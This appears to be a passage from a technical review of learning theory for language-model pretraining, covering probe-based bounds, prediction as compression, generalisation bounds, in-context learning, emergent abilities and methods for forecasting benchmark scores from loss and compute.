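Suppose the average amounts of red, green and blue are (0.8, 0.7, 0.4) for deserts, (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) for forests and (0.1, 0.3, 0.7) for seas. For a picture that is 70% likely to be a desert, 10% a forest and 20% a sea, the best colour prediction is (0.60, 0.60, 0.44). No other mixture of the three averages gives that colour, so a linear probe can recover the three probabilities from it. To predict the colour, the network had to learn to estimate these probabilities. The probe would fail if two classes had the same average colour.

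With $k$ classes, $n$ labelled examples and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the probe's excess error is at most about $k\sigma^2/n$. The number of labels needed therefore depends on the number of classes, not the number of pixels.

Conditional independence rarely holds exactly, so Lee and colleagues extend the result to approximate independence, with an error that grows in proportion to the remaining dependence. They also allow for hidden variables besides the label. For example, the missing front of a building in a picture can nearly be filled in if the architectural style and the position of the windows are known, but not from the label "building" alone.

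A poor match between the pretraining task and the later task can increase the number of labels needed. *Can Pretext-Based Self-Supervised Learning Be Boosted by Downstream Data?* (Teng, Huang and He, 2021) describes this effect for normally distributed data. With conditional independence, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to the dimension of the label (say, 10). Without it, the number is roughly proportional to the dimension of the hidden part (say, 1,000). Without any pretraining, it would be proportional to the dimension of the input (say, 100,000).

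### Replacing labels with unlabelled data

A low task loss after pretraining doesn't prove that pretraining was worthwhile, because training on the labels alone might have done as well. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, raise this objection to several earlier results, including those of Arora and colleagues and Saunshi and colleagues. Their own theorem compares the two approaches for a broad class of methods. They assume that a hidden representation links each input to its label, and that the model learns the representation from $m$ unlabelled examples and then the task from $n$ labelled ones. The guarantees on excess error, again up to constants and logarithms, are

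$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{K_{\text{rep}}}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{K_{\text{task}}}{n}}}_{\text{with pretraining}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{K_{\text{both}}}{n}}}_{\text{labels alone}}$$

Each $K$ measures how many different functions the learner can choose among. Suppose the representation has a complexity of a million, the task 100, and the two together 1,000,100. With 10 billion unlabelled examples and 10,000 labels, the first guarantee is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. The second is 10 with the same number of labels, and lowering it to 0.11 would take about 83 million. Both guarantees are upper limits on error, and the theorem compares only these limits, so the actual errors could be closer together.

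Arora and colleagues did measure a saving in labels. With a tenth of the labels for photographs in 100 categories, their contrastive network beat one trained on those labels alone by almost 4 percentage points at sorting photographs into all 100 categories, and by 5 at telling two categories apart.

The theorem of Ge and colleagues also requires the unlabelled data to be informative. This means that a model that matches the distribution of the inputs must also come close to the right representation, apart from differences that don't matter for the task, such as how it numbers the clusters. The condition fails if, for example, the inputs are pure random noise and the representation is $z = Ax$ for some unknown matrix $A$. The distribution of the inputs is then the same whatever $A$ is, so even an infinite supply of them gives no information about $A$.

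### Next-word prediction as sentence completion

Saunshi and colleagues studied language models directly. They connect pretraining to classification by showing that many classification tasks can be recast as sentence completion. For example, a film review can be classified by adding "This movie is" to the end and comparing the probabilities of the next word. If "good" and "interesting" are likelier than "bad" and "boring", the review is probably positive. "This article is about" works similarly for news articles. A linear probe can make this comparison by giving some words' probabilities positive weights and others negative weights.

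Let $\epsilon$ be the model's reducible loss. Then

$$\ell_{\text{task}} \le \ell_0 + \frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{s}}$$

The first term, $\ell_0$, is the task loss a probe would have if it were given the true next-word probabilities. It is small if the task is unambiguous. Here $p$ is the probability that the next word reveals the answer, and $s$ is the share of the pretraining text that resembles the task's text.

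The proof uses the loss to bound the errors in the model's probabilities, then uses that bound to limit the error on the task. The reducible loss $\epsilon$ is the average divergence between the true next-word probabilities and the model's. For a text with divergence $\epsilon$, Pinsker's inequality implies that the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The probe may need weights as large as $1/p$ to amplify the signal when informative words are rare, and these weights amplify the model's errors equally. The model might also make all its errors on the kind of text that the task uses, so the proof divides $\epsilon$ by $s$.

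The experiments with GPT-2 support the completion idea:

| Input to the linear probe | Film reviews | With a prompt | News, four topics | With a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 768 features | 87.5% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| Probabilities of up to 30 chosen words | 82.6% | 85.4% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7% | 79.1% | 75.4% | 75.1% |

A few word probabilities alone give most of the accuracy of the full features. Prompts usually help, which the formula implies they should if they raise $p$. But the full features are always more accurate than the word probabilities, and Saunshi and colleagues say their theory may not fully explain why.

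### How loose the bound is

Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.157 nats under the refitted formula. Taking $\ell_0$ as zero gives the following limits on the error rate, with values of $p$ and $s$ chosen for illustration. (The task loss can be the hinge loss, which is never lower than the error rate.)

| Telling next words, $p$ | Text like the task's, $s$ | Bound at Chinchilla's loss | Reducible loss needed for a 10% bound |
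|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 56% | 0.005 nats |
| 10% | 100% | 560% | 0.00005 nats |
| 10% | 0.1% | 17,700% | 0.00000005 nats |

Even in the first row, where every next word reveals the answer and the whole corpus resembles the task, the bound is worse than tossing a coin. The bounds in the other rows are 100% or more, so they guarantee nothing. According to the refitted scaling law, lowering the bound to 10% would take about 250 million times Chinchilla's compute in the first row and about $10^{36}$ times in the last. Yet the small GPT-2 had an error rate of only 12.5% on film reviews.

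Much of the bound's looseness comes from assuming the worst about where the model makes its mistakes. If the mistakes are spread randomly over all text, $s$ effectively drops out, and the last row becomes the same as the second. The proof also assumes that every error in the predicted probabilities pushes the probe towards the wrong answer, whereas in practice many would cancel out. The bound's shape may be more useful than its numerical value, since Saunshi and colleagues found in their experiments that task loss behaved roughly like the square root of $\epsilon$.

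### What token prediction determines

The completion theorem starts from next-word probabilities and doesn't describe how a model organises its vocabulary. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, fills in some of this. Let $u_v$ be the embedding of token $v$, and let $h$ be the list of numbers that the model computes for the current context. The token's score, which goes into the softmax, is $u_v^\top h$. Wang proves that accurate prediction places two tokens close together if they occur in similar contexts and keeps them apart if they don't:

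$$H \approx \sqrt{1 - e^{-a d^2}}, \qquad \text{with an error of at most } \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{p_v}}$$

$H$ is the Hellinger distance between the tokens' contexts. It ranges from 0 for identical contexts to 1 for contexts with no overlap. $d$ is the distance between the tokens' embeddings, $p_v$ is the frequency of the rarer token, and $a$ lies between two positive constants that depend on the model.

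Prediction doesn't determine the individual numbers in $h$ and $u_v$, because multiplying every $h$ by an invertible matrix and every $u_v$ by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves all the scores unchanged. A linear probe can work equally well on either version, since its weights can be adjusted to compensate.

Wang's classification example is deciding whether "Jordan" in "traveled to Jordan" is a place. Other place names would fit the same gap, so the context representation already suggests that the word is a place. The probe's error depends on the reducible loss, how tightly the tokens of each class cluster, how well the evidence from those tokens matches the label, and the number of labelled examples. Adding labels reduces only the part of the error that comes from having a limited number of them.

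Wang tested the theory on an artificial language of 48 tokens in 16 groups of synonyms. A small transformer trained only to predict the next token was given no group labels, but the distances between its group embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true differences in context. Applying a one-layer block twice instead of once lowered the reducible loss from 0.144 to 0.119 nats. Further repeats didn't help, but a two-layer block reached 0.074 nats in a single pass.

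This bound is also very loose for real language models. At Chinchilla's reducible loss, the error term is below 1 only for tokens that make up more than 16% of all text, and no ordinary word is that common.

Wang also derives a benefit for post-training. If only $k$ tokens are plausible in each context, reinforcement learning can choose among those instead of the whole vocabulary, and part of the bound on lost reward grows with $\log k$ instead of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For 50 plausible tokens out of 100,000, the logarithm is 3.9 instead of 11.5. But the bound has another term proportional to $k^2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the reducible loss, so with 50 plausible tokens the bound is useful only if $\epsilon$ is well below 0.0004 nats.

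### Poor objectives and missing networks

If the pretraining objective suits a task badly, a developer might first use some labelled data to train a filter that keeps only the information in the inputs that matters for the label, then pretrain on the filtered inputs. Teng and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of data, if the labelled examples are too few compared with the number of features the filter produces, training yields a filter that either keeps irrelevant information or loses useful information, even with unlimited unlabelled data. With fewer labelled examples than features, a linear classifier can fit the labels perfectly with almost any filter, so the labels barely constrain which filter training selects. The theorem doesn't rule out that this works with enough labels, and it concerns filtering before pretraining, not fine-tuning afterwards.

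A deeper objection is that many of these bounds don't take into account which network is used. The completion theorem holds for any language model, even a table of word counts, and gives two models with the same loss the same guarantee. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) argues that a full explanation must also include inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a network and its training method to prefer some solutions over others. If crops of different photographs never overlap, a network could reach a low contrastive loss by giving each photograph an arbitrary code, even with the codes for cats and dogs mixed together. Real networks tend to give similar pictures similar codes, which the loss alone doesn't explain.

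Saunshi and colleagues deliberately left architecture and training out of their 2020 theorem because deep learning theory was too undeveloped to include them. Later work has begun to include architecture. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that a network of limited capacity finds the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. It then needs far fewer dimensions than there are clusters in the data, which the earlier spectral theorem didn't allow. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when the training pairs don't meet a diversity condition, contrastive learning can't recover the data's underlying structure, however much data it has, unless the network's design supplies the missing constraint.

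### What a forecaster can use

The completion theorem gives some idea of which tasks should improve as loss falls. The best candidates use text that is common in the corpus and have clear answers that affect the next few words. Judging the tone of a review and identifying the topic of an article are examples. By the formula, a task whose text is 100 times rarer needs a reducible loss 100 times lower for the same guarantee, and so does a task for which the words that reveal its answer are 10 times rarer. These differences apply only to the guarantees, so a model may still learn the rarer task first.

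Under the refitted scaling law, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, which lowers the square-root term by about 18%. To predict a date from the theorems, a forecaster would also need $p$, $s$ and $\ell_0$ for the task and a bound close to the real error.

These theorems don't give thresholds either. The guarantee improves smoothly as $\epsilon$ falls, and it only sets an upper limit on a model's error. Showing that an ability must be absent above a certain loss would require a lower limit, which none of the theorems provides. Most of them also concern choosing among a few fixed classes with a linear probe. They don't cover repairing a program, which takes a long series of correct decisions, or learning a new task from examples in the prompt, which uses no probe. For abilities like these, forecasters must rely on other theories and on measured benchmark results.

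## Prediction as compression, and what it makes a model learn

A more general argument about what pretraining teaches starts from file compression. Any program that predicts text can also compress it, and better predictions give smaller files. Text comes from people who calculate, describe places and argue with each other. So, the argument goes, a program that compresses all kinds of text very well must have learned something about calculation, places and people.

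### From probabilities to a file

Arithmetic coding turns a text into a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides that range among all the tokens in the vocabulary, in a fixed order, giving each a share equal to the model's probability for it. It keeps the actual token's share, divides that up using the probabilities for the next token, and so on. Take "She poured the tea into a cup" again, with invented figures for the tokens that come earlier in the order:

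| Actual next token | Probability | Total probability of earlier tokens in the order | Range kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.600 to 0.800 |
| into | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.660 to 0.760 |
| a | 0.25 | 0 | 0.660 to 0.685 |
| cup | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.665 to 0.675 |

The last range is 0.01 wide, which is the probability of the whole phrase. The encoder then finds a short string of bits that identifies a place inside it. Each bit picks the lower or upper half of what remains, so 10101011 leads to the range from 0.6680 to 0.6719, which fits inside the last range. That takes 8 bits, while storing the phrase's 14 letters and spaces at the usual 8 bits each takes 112. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions and recovers the tokens one by one.

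A text with probability $p$ needs $-\log_2 p$ bits, plus at most two more for the whole text. For the phrase, $-\log_2 p$ is 6.64, which is its total loss converted from nats to bits. Training a model to a lower loss is therefore the same as training it to produce smaller files. Conversely, if adding a token makes a compressed file 3 bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that token a probability of 1/8.

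Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with Chinchilla on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, grey image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general files) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
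| FLAC (audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract reports that Chinchilla compressed images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. Chinchilla learned mostly from text, yet it beat the formats designed for images and speech. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the image and speech files. Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's results to its ability to pick up patterns from the data it is compressing.

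These figures leave out the model itself, which the decoder also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so it is useless for compressing one gigabyte and would only be worthwhile for terabytes of data.

### From compression to knowledge

Suppose a file contains a thousand multiplication problems with their answers. A program that treats all digits as equally likely needs about 3.3 bits to store each digit of an answer, while one that can multiply needs almost none.

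Ray Solomonoff gave the general version of this idea in 1964. His predictor averages the predictions of every possible prediction program $q$, and gives a program of $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so that short programs count for more:

$$M(x) = \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\, q(x)$$

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking logarithms gives, for every program $q$,

$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

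If a million-bit program perfectly describes how a text was generated, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most a million more bits than that program to encode the text, however long the text is. Over a trillion tokens, that is at most a millionth of a bit per token.

This result is a theorem, but applying it to language models takes further argument. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Gradient descent searches among networks of one kind and stops well before the lowest possible loss. Arithmetic is a tiny share of text, so a model could compress prose very well without ever learning to multiply. The theorem also covers only the predictions, not how a program arrives at them. As Delétang and colleagues note, good compression doesn't strongly guarantee good writing, because small errors accumulate when a model continues from its own output.

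*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, considers the objection that a zip program compresses text without understanding any of it. It argues that even this program is sensitive to some structure in the text, but accepts that compression alone doesn't settle what has been understood.

### How a short description limits overfitting

Compression also helps explain why very large models don't simply memorise their training text. A description of $b$ bits can single out one of at most $2^b$ models. The fewer models there were to choose from, the less likely the chosen one is to fit the training text by luck. So if a trained model has a short description, its loss on new text should be close to its training loss.

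Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, turned this into a bound for real language models. Let $s$ be the size of the model's description in nats, divided by the number of training tokens, and let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary. With high probability,

$$\text{test loss} - \text{training loss} \le s \ln V + \sqrt{2s} + \sigma\sqrt{s} + \text{rounding cost}$$

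Rounding each parameter to a few bits shortens the description, and the last term is the loss that rounding adds. The second term accounts for mixing a little probability for every token into the model's predictions, which limits the loss on any single token. $\sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Strictly, the test loss is for the model after rounding and mixing, and the training loss is for the original model.

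For a compute-optimal model with 20 tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, the model's description takes 0.15 bits per training token, or 0.10 nats, which Finzi and colleagues round up to 1/9. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the four terms of the bound are about 1.22, 0.47, 0.03 and 0.10 nats, or 1.8 in total. A model with a training loss of 2 nats is therefore guaranteed a test loss below 4, while random guessing would give 11. The bound is far from tight, since the real gap between training and test loss is tiny when the model sees each text only once or a few times.

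If models grow while tokens per parameter stay at 20, it isn't obvious that the bound should improve. Finzi and colleagues tested whether it does on the Pythia models, a family whose training data and intermediate versions are public. With 4 bits per parameter, $\sigma$ and the rounding cost both fell as the models grew, but the two largest terms stayed the same.

Their stronger argument measures the description in another way. Imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each token with the current model, and then both train on it. At the end the receiver has the whole text and also the trained model. The total cost is the area under the loss curve, and subtracting what the text would have cost with the final model leaves an upper estimate of the information in the model:

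$$\text{information} \lesssim \sum_{t=1}^{D} \left(L_t - L_D\right) \propto D^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L_t$ is the loss after $t$ tokens, and the last step assumes the loss follows the Chinchilla formula. With $\beta$ at 0.37, training on ten times as much text puts only 4.3 times as much information into the model. The information per training token falls to 43% of what it was, and the bound shrinks with it.

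On the Pythia models, this second estimate gave a worse bound than rounding did, though the curves suggest it becomes the better one at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The estimate also assumes the shape of the loss curve, so it can't explain why learning slows down in this way. Both versions cover only new next tokens after passages from the training text, not entirely new documents.

A longer context can improve a model's predictions while widening the gap between its training and test loss. In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026) found that longer contexts lowered both losses on TinyStories, but usually lowered training loss more.

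### Text that no small test can tell apart

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that under certain conditions next-token training must produce coherent paragraphs, even though it rewards only one token at a time. They consider tests that take a passage and the next $k$ tokens as input and estimate whether a person or the model wrote those tokens. A test might check grammar or whether a calculation is correct.

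Suppose some test flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, by a margin $g$. Then a better model exists. It lowers the probability of every continuation that the test flags and raises the others to compensate. Cao and Vempala show that this reduces the loss by at least

$$\frac{g^2}{4k} \text{ nats per token}$$

and that a somewhat larger network can carry it out. So if a developer trains a network to the lowest loss possible for its size, and a slightly larger one would hardly do better, no small test can have a margin of $g$. The developer never needs to know what the tests are. The required network size grows only polynomially with $k$ and with the size of the test, and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

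The formula also shows that a visible flaw might add very little to the loss. With a margin of 10 percentage points over 10 tokens, the guaranteed improvement is 0.00025 nats per token.

The proof is for recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss. Its limit on running time is enormous and grows exponentially with $k$. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Someone who picks the primes first and multiplies them can easily write such sentences, and the answer is easy to check. But a next-token model is given the product first and has to factor it. If factoring is as hard as most computer scientists believe, a model with limited computation per token must fail once the numbers are long enough.

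### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning means getting better at a task from the text in the prompt, with no change to the parameters. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that this ability follows from the training objective. To reach the lowest total loss, a model must reach the lowest possible loss at every position in the text. If the statistics of the text don't depend on position, an ideal predictor's average uncertainty can't rise as it sees more context, and it usually falls. A model close to the lowest loss must therefore use the earlier text.

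This matters most when the training data mix many sources. In one of their experiments, half the sequences mention only Mr. Dursley and the other half only Mr. Wonka. The first time "Mr." appears in a sequence, even a perfect model can only give each name a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. Once the first name has appeared, a perfect model can predict every later one with certainty. The small transformers trained in the experiment learned to do this.

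In another experiment, each sequence records flips of one coin, drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. With many coins in the bag, the average reducible loss after $n$ flips is about $1/(2n)$ nats, so it falls from 0.05 after 10 flips to 0.005 after 100. The loss on a fair coin rises at first, because the first few flips make the coin look biased. How well a model learns one coin depends on which other coins were in the training data.

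These results cover only prompts that resemble the training data. Riechers and colleagues leave open how well a model learns a kind of task absent from pretraining, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

### Features with no immediate use

Researchers have found that models trained only to predict the next token also learn features that don't help with that prediction. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) identifies two indirect ways in which training can produce them. In a transformer, later positions can use what the network computed at earlier ones, so training to reduce the error on a later token also adjusts the earlier computation (pre-caching). And because the network uses the same parameters at every position, a feature that is useful at one position appears at others as well (circuit sharing).

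They tested this on a transformer trained on move lists from Othello, a board game. Linear probes can read the state of the board from such a model, although its training data include no boards. The probes did better on squares that affected which moves were legal next. For the other squares, the direct training signal was indistinguishable from zero, and only pre-caching and circuit sharing had a clearly positive effect. These results explain why earlier studies found both a model of the board and many faults in it. They also support a weaker version of the compression argument, in which a predictor learns about the process behind its data most reliably where doing so lowers the loss soonest.

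Rofin and colleagues also trained small models on TinyStories with pre-caching blocked. The loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29 nats, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about as well as before. In Gemma 2, a Google language model, the features that mattered most for later tokens, relative to how much they mattered for the next token, were disproportionately about code and other formal text.

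### Does better compression go with higher scores?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models from many developers on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area, they collected about 100 million characters of recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode it. They gave every model the same context length.

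The average score fell almost in a straight line as the number of bits rose, with a correlation of −0.93 and a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Within each area the correlation was about −0.95. It was much weaker when the text didn't match the task, such as when Huang and colleagues compared knowledge scores with compression of code. They left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had probably trained on benchmark questions, and their scores were well above the line.

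The study covers only well-trained base models and short contexts. Models with more parameters and training text tend to do better on both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that compression itself produces the abilities.

The straight line may also come from a narrow range of models. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested newer code models on several programming languages and on explaining and repairing code as well as writing it. They first gave every model a little extra training on answer formats, so that badly formatted answers wouldn't hide its ability. The logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself, followed a straight line, with a correlation of −0.956. They suggest the earlier study covered only one end of the score's curve, where it looks straight.

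A straight line and the logarithmic rule extrapolate differently. Suppose a model scores 20% at 0.5 bits per character and its successor scores 40% at 0.4. At 0.3 bits, the straight line predicts 60% and the logarithmic rule 80%. At 0.2 bits the logarithmic rule predicts an impossible 160%, so it must also fail at some point. Xuyang and colleagues say their fit isn't accurate enough to calculate a model's score. The fit was also worse for single tasks, and poor for the database language SQL.

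### Low perplexity with wrong answers

Loss depends on both accuracy and confidence, so a more accurate model can have a higher loss. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability. If it is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence, its loss is 0.61 nats. A model that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.93 nats, so choosing by loss would pick the less accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) derives how much accuracy has to rise to make up for a given rise in confidence.

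They also prove that transformers of a broad class can have low perplexity and still give a wrong answer. If such a model confidently copies every prefix of some infinite string of bits, it must copy some other strings wrongly, with almost the same perplexity. For example, suppose the model is given a string of 1,000 zeros, and another of 999 zeros and a final 1. Changing one token in a long input hardly changes the model's output, so it ends both copies with a zero. If it gives each correct zero a probability of 99.99% and the final 1 a probability of 0.01%, the mistake adds 9.2 nats to the total loss, but the average loss per token is only about 0.009 nats. The perplexity on the second string is then about 1.009, close to the perfect score of 1, even though the copy is wrong.

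Veličković and colleagues tried these strings on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The results were noisy, but as the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed while the perplexities of the two strings converged. The proof assumes that the model always outputs its most likely token, though the researchers argue that a similar problem arises with random sampling.

Ordinary documents can have the same problem when only a few words depend on something many pages earlier. Veličković and colleagues cite Fang et al. (2025), who argue that averaging over thousands of tokens can hide whether a model uses a long context at all. Fang et al. propose calculating perplexity over far fewer tokens instead.

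## From loss to benchmark scores

Many benchmarks give credit only for an answer that is right from beginning to end, which can turn a smooth fall in loss into an abrupt rise in scores. Suppose that an answer has $k$ tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and that its mistakes are independent. If the loss on each answer token is $\ell$, then $p = e^{-\ell}$ and

$$\text{accuracy} = p^k = e^{-k\ell}$$

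In the table below, $\ell$ starts at 1.6 nats and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The numbers are invented, but the loss follows an ordinary power law:

| Compute (relative) | Loss per answer token | Accuracy, $k=1$ | Accuracy, $k=10$ | Wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 20% | 0.00001% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
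| 1,000 | 0.20 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

Accuracy on one-token answers climbs from the start, while accuracy on ten-token answers stays near zero for the first hundredfold increase in compute, then rises from 2% to 61% over the next thousandfold. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. On 1,000 ten-token questions, the model in the second row would most likely get none right, so its score wouldn't distinguish it from the model in the first row.

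### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations of training compute and then improved sharply, while Google's LaMDA models did so at about $10^{23}$. On MMLU, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations did no better than guessing, and models trained with $3 \times 10^{23}$ to $5 \times 10^{23}$ did much better.

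Benchmark scores that stay flat as models grow can still rise at larger scales. The largest GPT-3 model and Chinchilla both scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or next-token training might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind, with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and it scored above chance.

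Wei and colleagues knew the scoring rule might matter. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that the loss on the right answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule produces most of the jumps. They tested four models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically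 with the length of the answer, as $p^k$ implies, although real mistakes aren't independent.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines the BIG-Bench results that another researcher had labelled emergent by hand. More than 92% of them used exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, which are both all-or-nothing scoring rules. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities.

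Some jumps in benchmark scores remain even with smoother metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats. On MMLU and C-Eval, improvement began at the same loss when measured by the Brier score or the probability of the right answer.

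*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that smoother measures remove some jumps in performance, but that results can still split into two groups when researchers repeat a training run with different random seeds. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes in small models, even under continuous measures of what happens inside them.

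Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below 2.2, a threshold that applies only to their text and tokenizer. They also trained 28 smaller models, all of which scored close to chance on the same four benchmarks. Someone who had only those models could not have forecast the rise, because their scores showed no trend to extrapolate.

A jump that comes only from the scoring rule is easier to forecast. A forecaster can measure $p$ on small models, extrapolate it, and raise it to the power $k$. Simply switching to a smoother score is less useful, because a program with one wrong token may not run, and its users care whether it runs.

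### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

Evaluators usually score a base model on a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities it gives to the options. The model gets the point if the right option has the highest probability, so accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the three wrong ones 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. The right option has half of the four options' combined probability, and the model answers correctly. A larger model has learned what sort of answer fits and gives the right option 6%, but it gives one tempting wrong option 8% and the other two 1% each. The right option's share falls to 37.5%, and the larger model answers incorrectly, even though it gives the right option three times the probability that the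 small model did.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Using five model families and 12 benchmarks, they calculated how strongly the score on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the options, that share fell to about 40%, and it fell further when they used accuracy. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

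The Brier score didn't restore the correlation, because it also uses each option's share of the probability. A smoother score can remove the jumps on long answers, but it doesn't make results on multiple-choice questions predictable. To predict those, a forecaster would also need to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change with compute.

### From compute to accuracy, in two steps or one

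Many forecasts go through loss. Meta's developers did this for Llama 3, their 2024 model, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They related training compute to the loss on the right options of a benchmark, and then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. A typical version is

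$$\ell = \frac{A}{C^{m}}, \qquad Q = b + \frac{h}{1 + e^{\,w(\ell - \ell_0)}}$$

where $Q$ is accuracy, $b$ is the score from guessing, $h$ is the height of the curve, $w$ is its steepness and $\ell_0$ is the loss at its midpoint. The finding that models with equal loss score alike is what justifies the second step.

The second step can magnify an error in the first. The curve's slope at its midpoint is $hw/4$. For a four-option test with $h = 0.75$ and a steepness of $w = 8$, the slope is 1.5 per nat, so an error of 0.05 nats in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points.

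Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, proposed to leave out the loss and fit accuracy directly to compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{m}}$$

This is the formula behind the ten-token column in the first table, where $-\ln(\text{accuracy})$ is $k\ell$ and $\ell$ is a power law. Krajewski and colleagues chose it because it fitted the data, and they don't offer a mechanism. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. If a model family then scores 20% at one compute budget and 40% at ten times that budget, the formula predicts 59% at a hundred times the original budget and 74% at a thousand times.

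They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. To test the formula, they fitted it to runs between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison of methods, the average error was 1.5 points for the direct formula and 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method. OpenAI also used a direct method to predict GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems.

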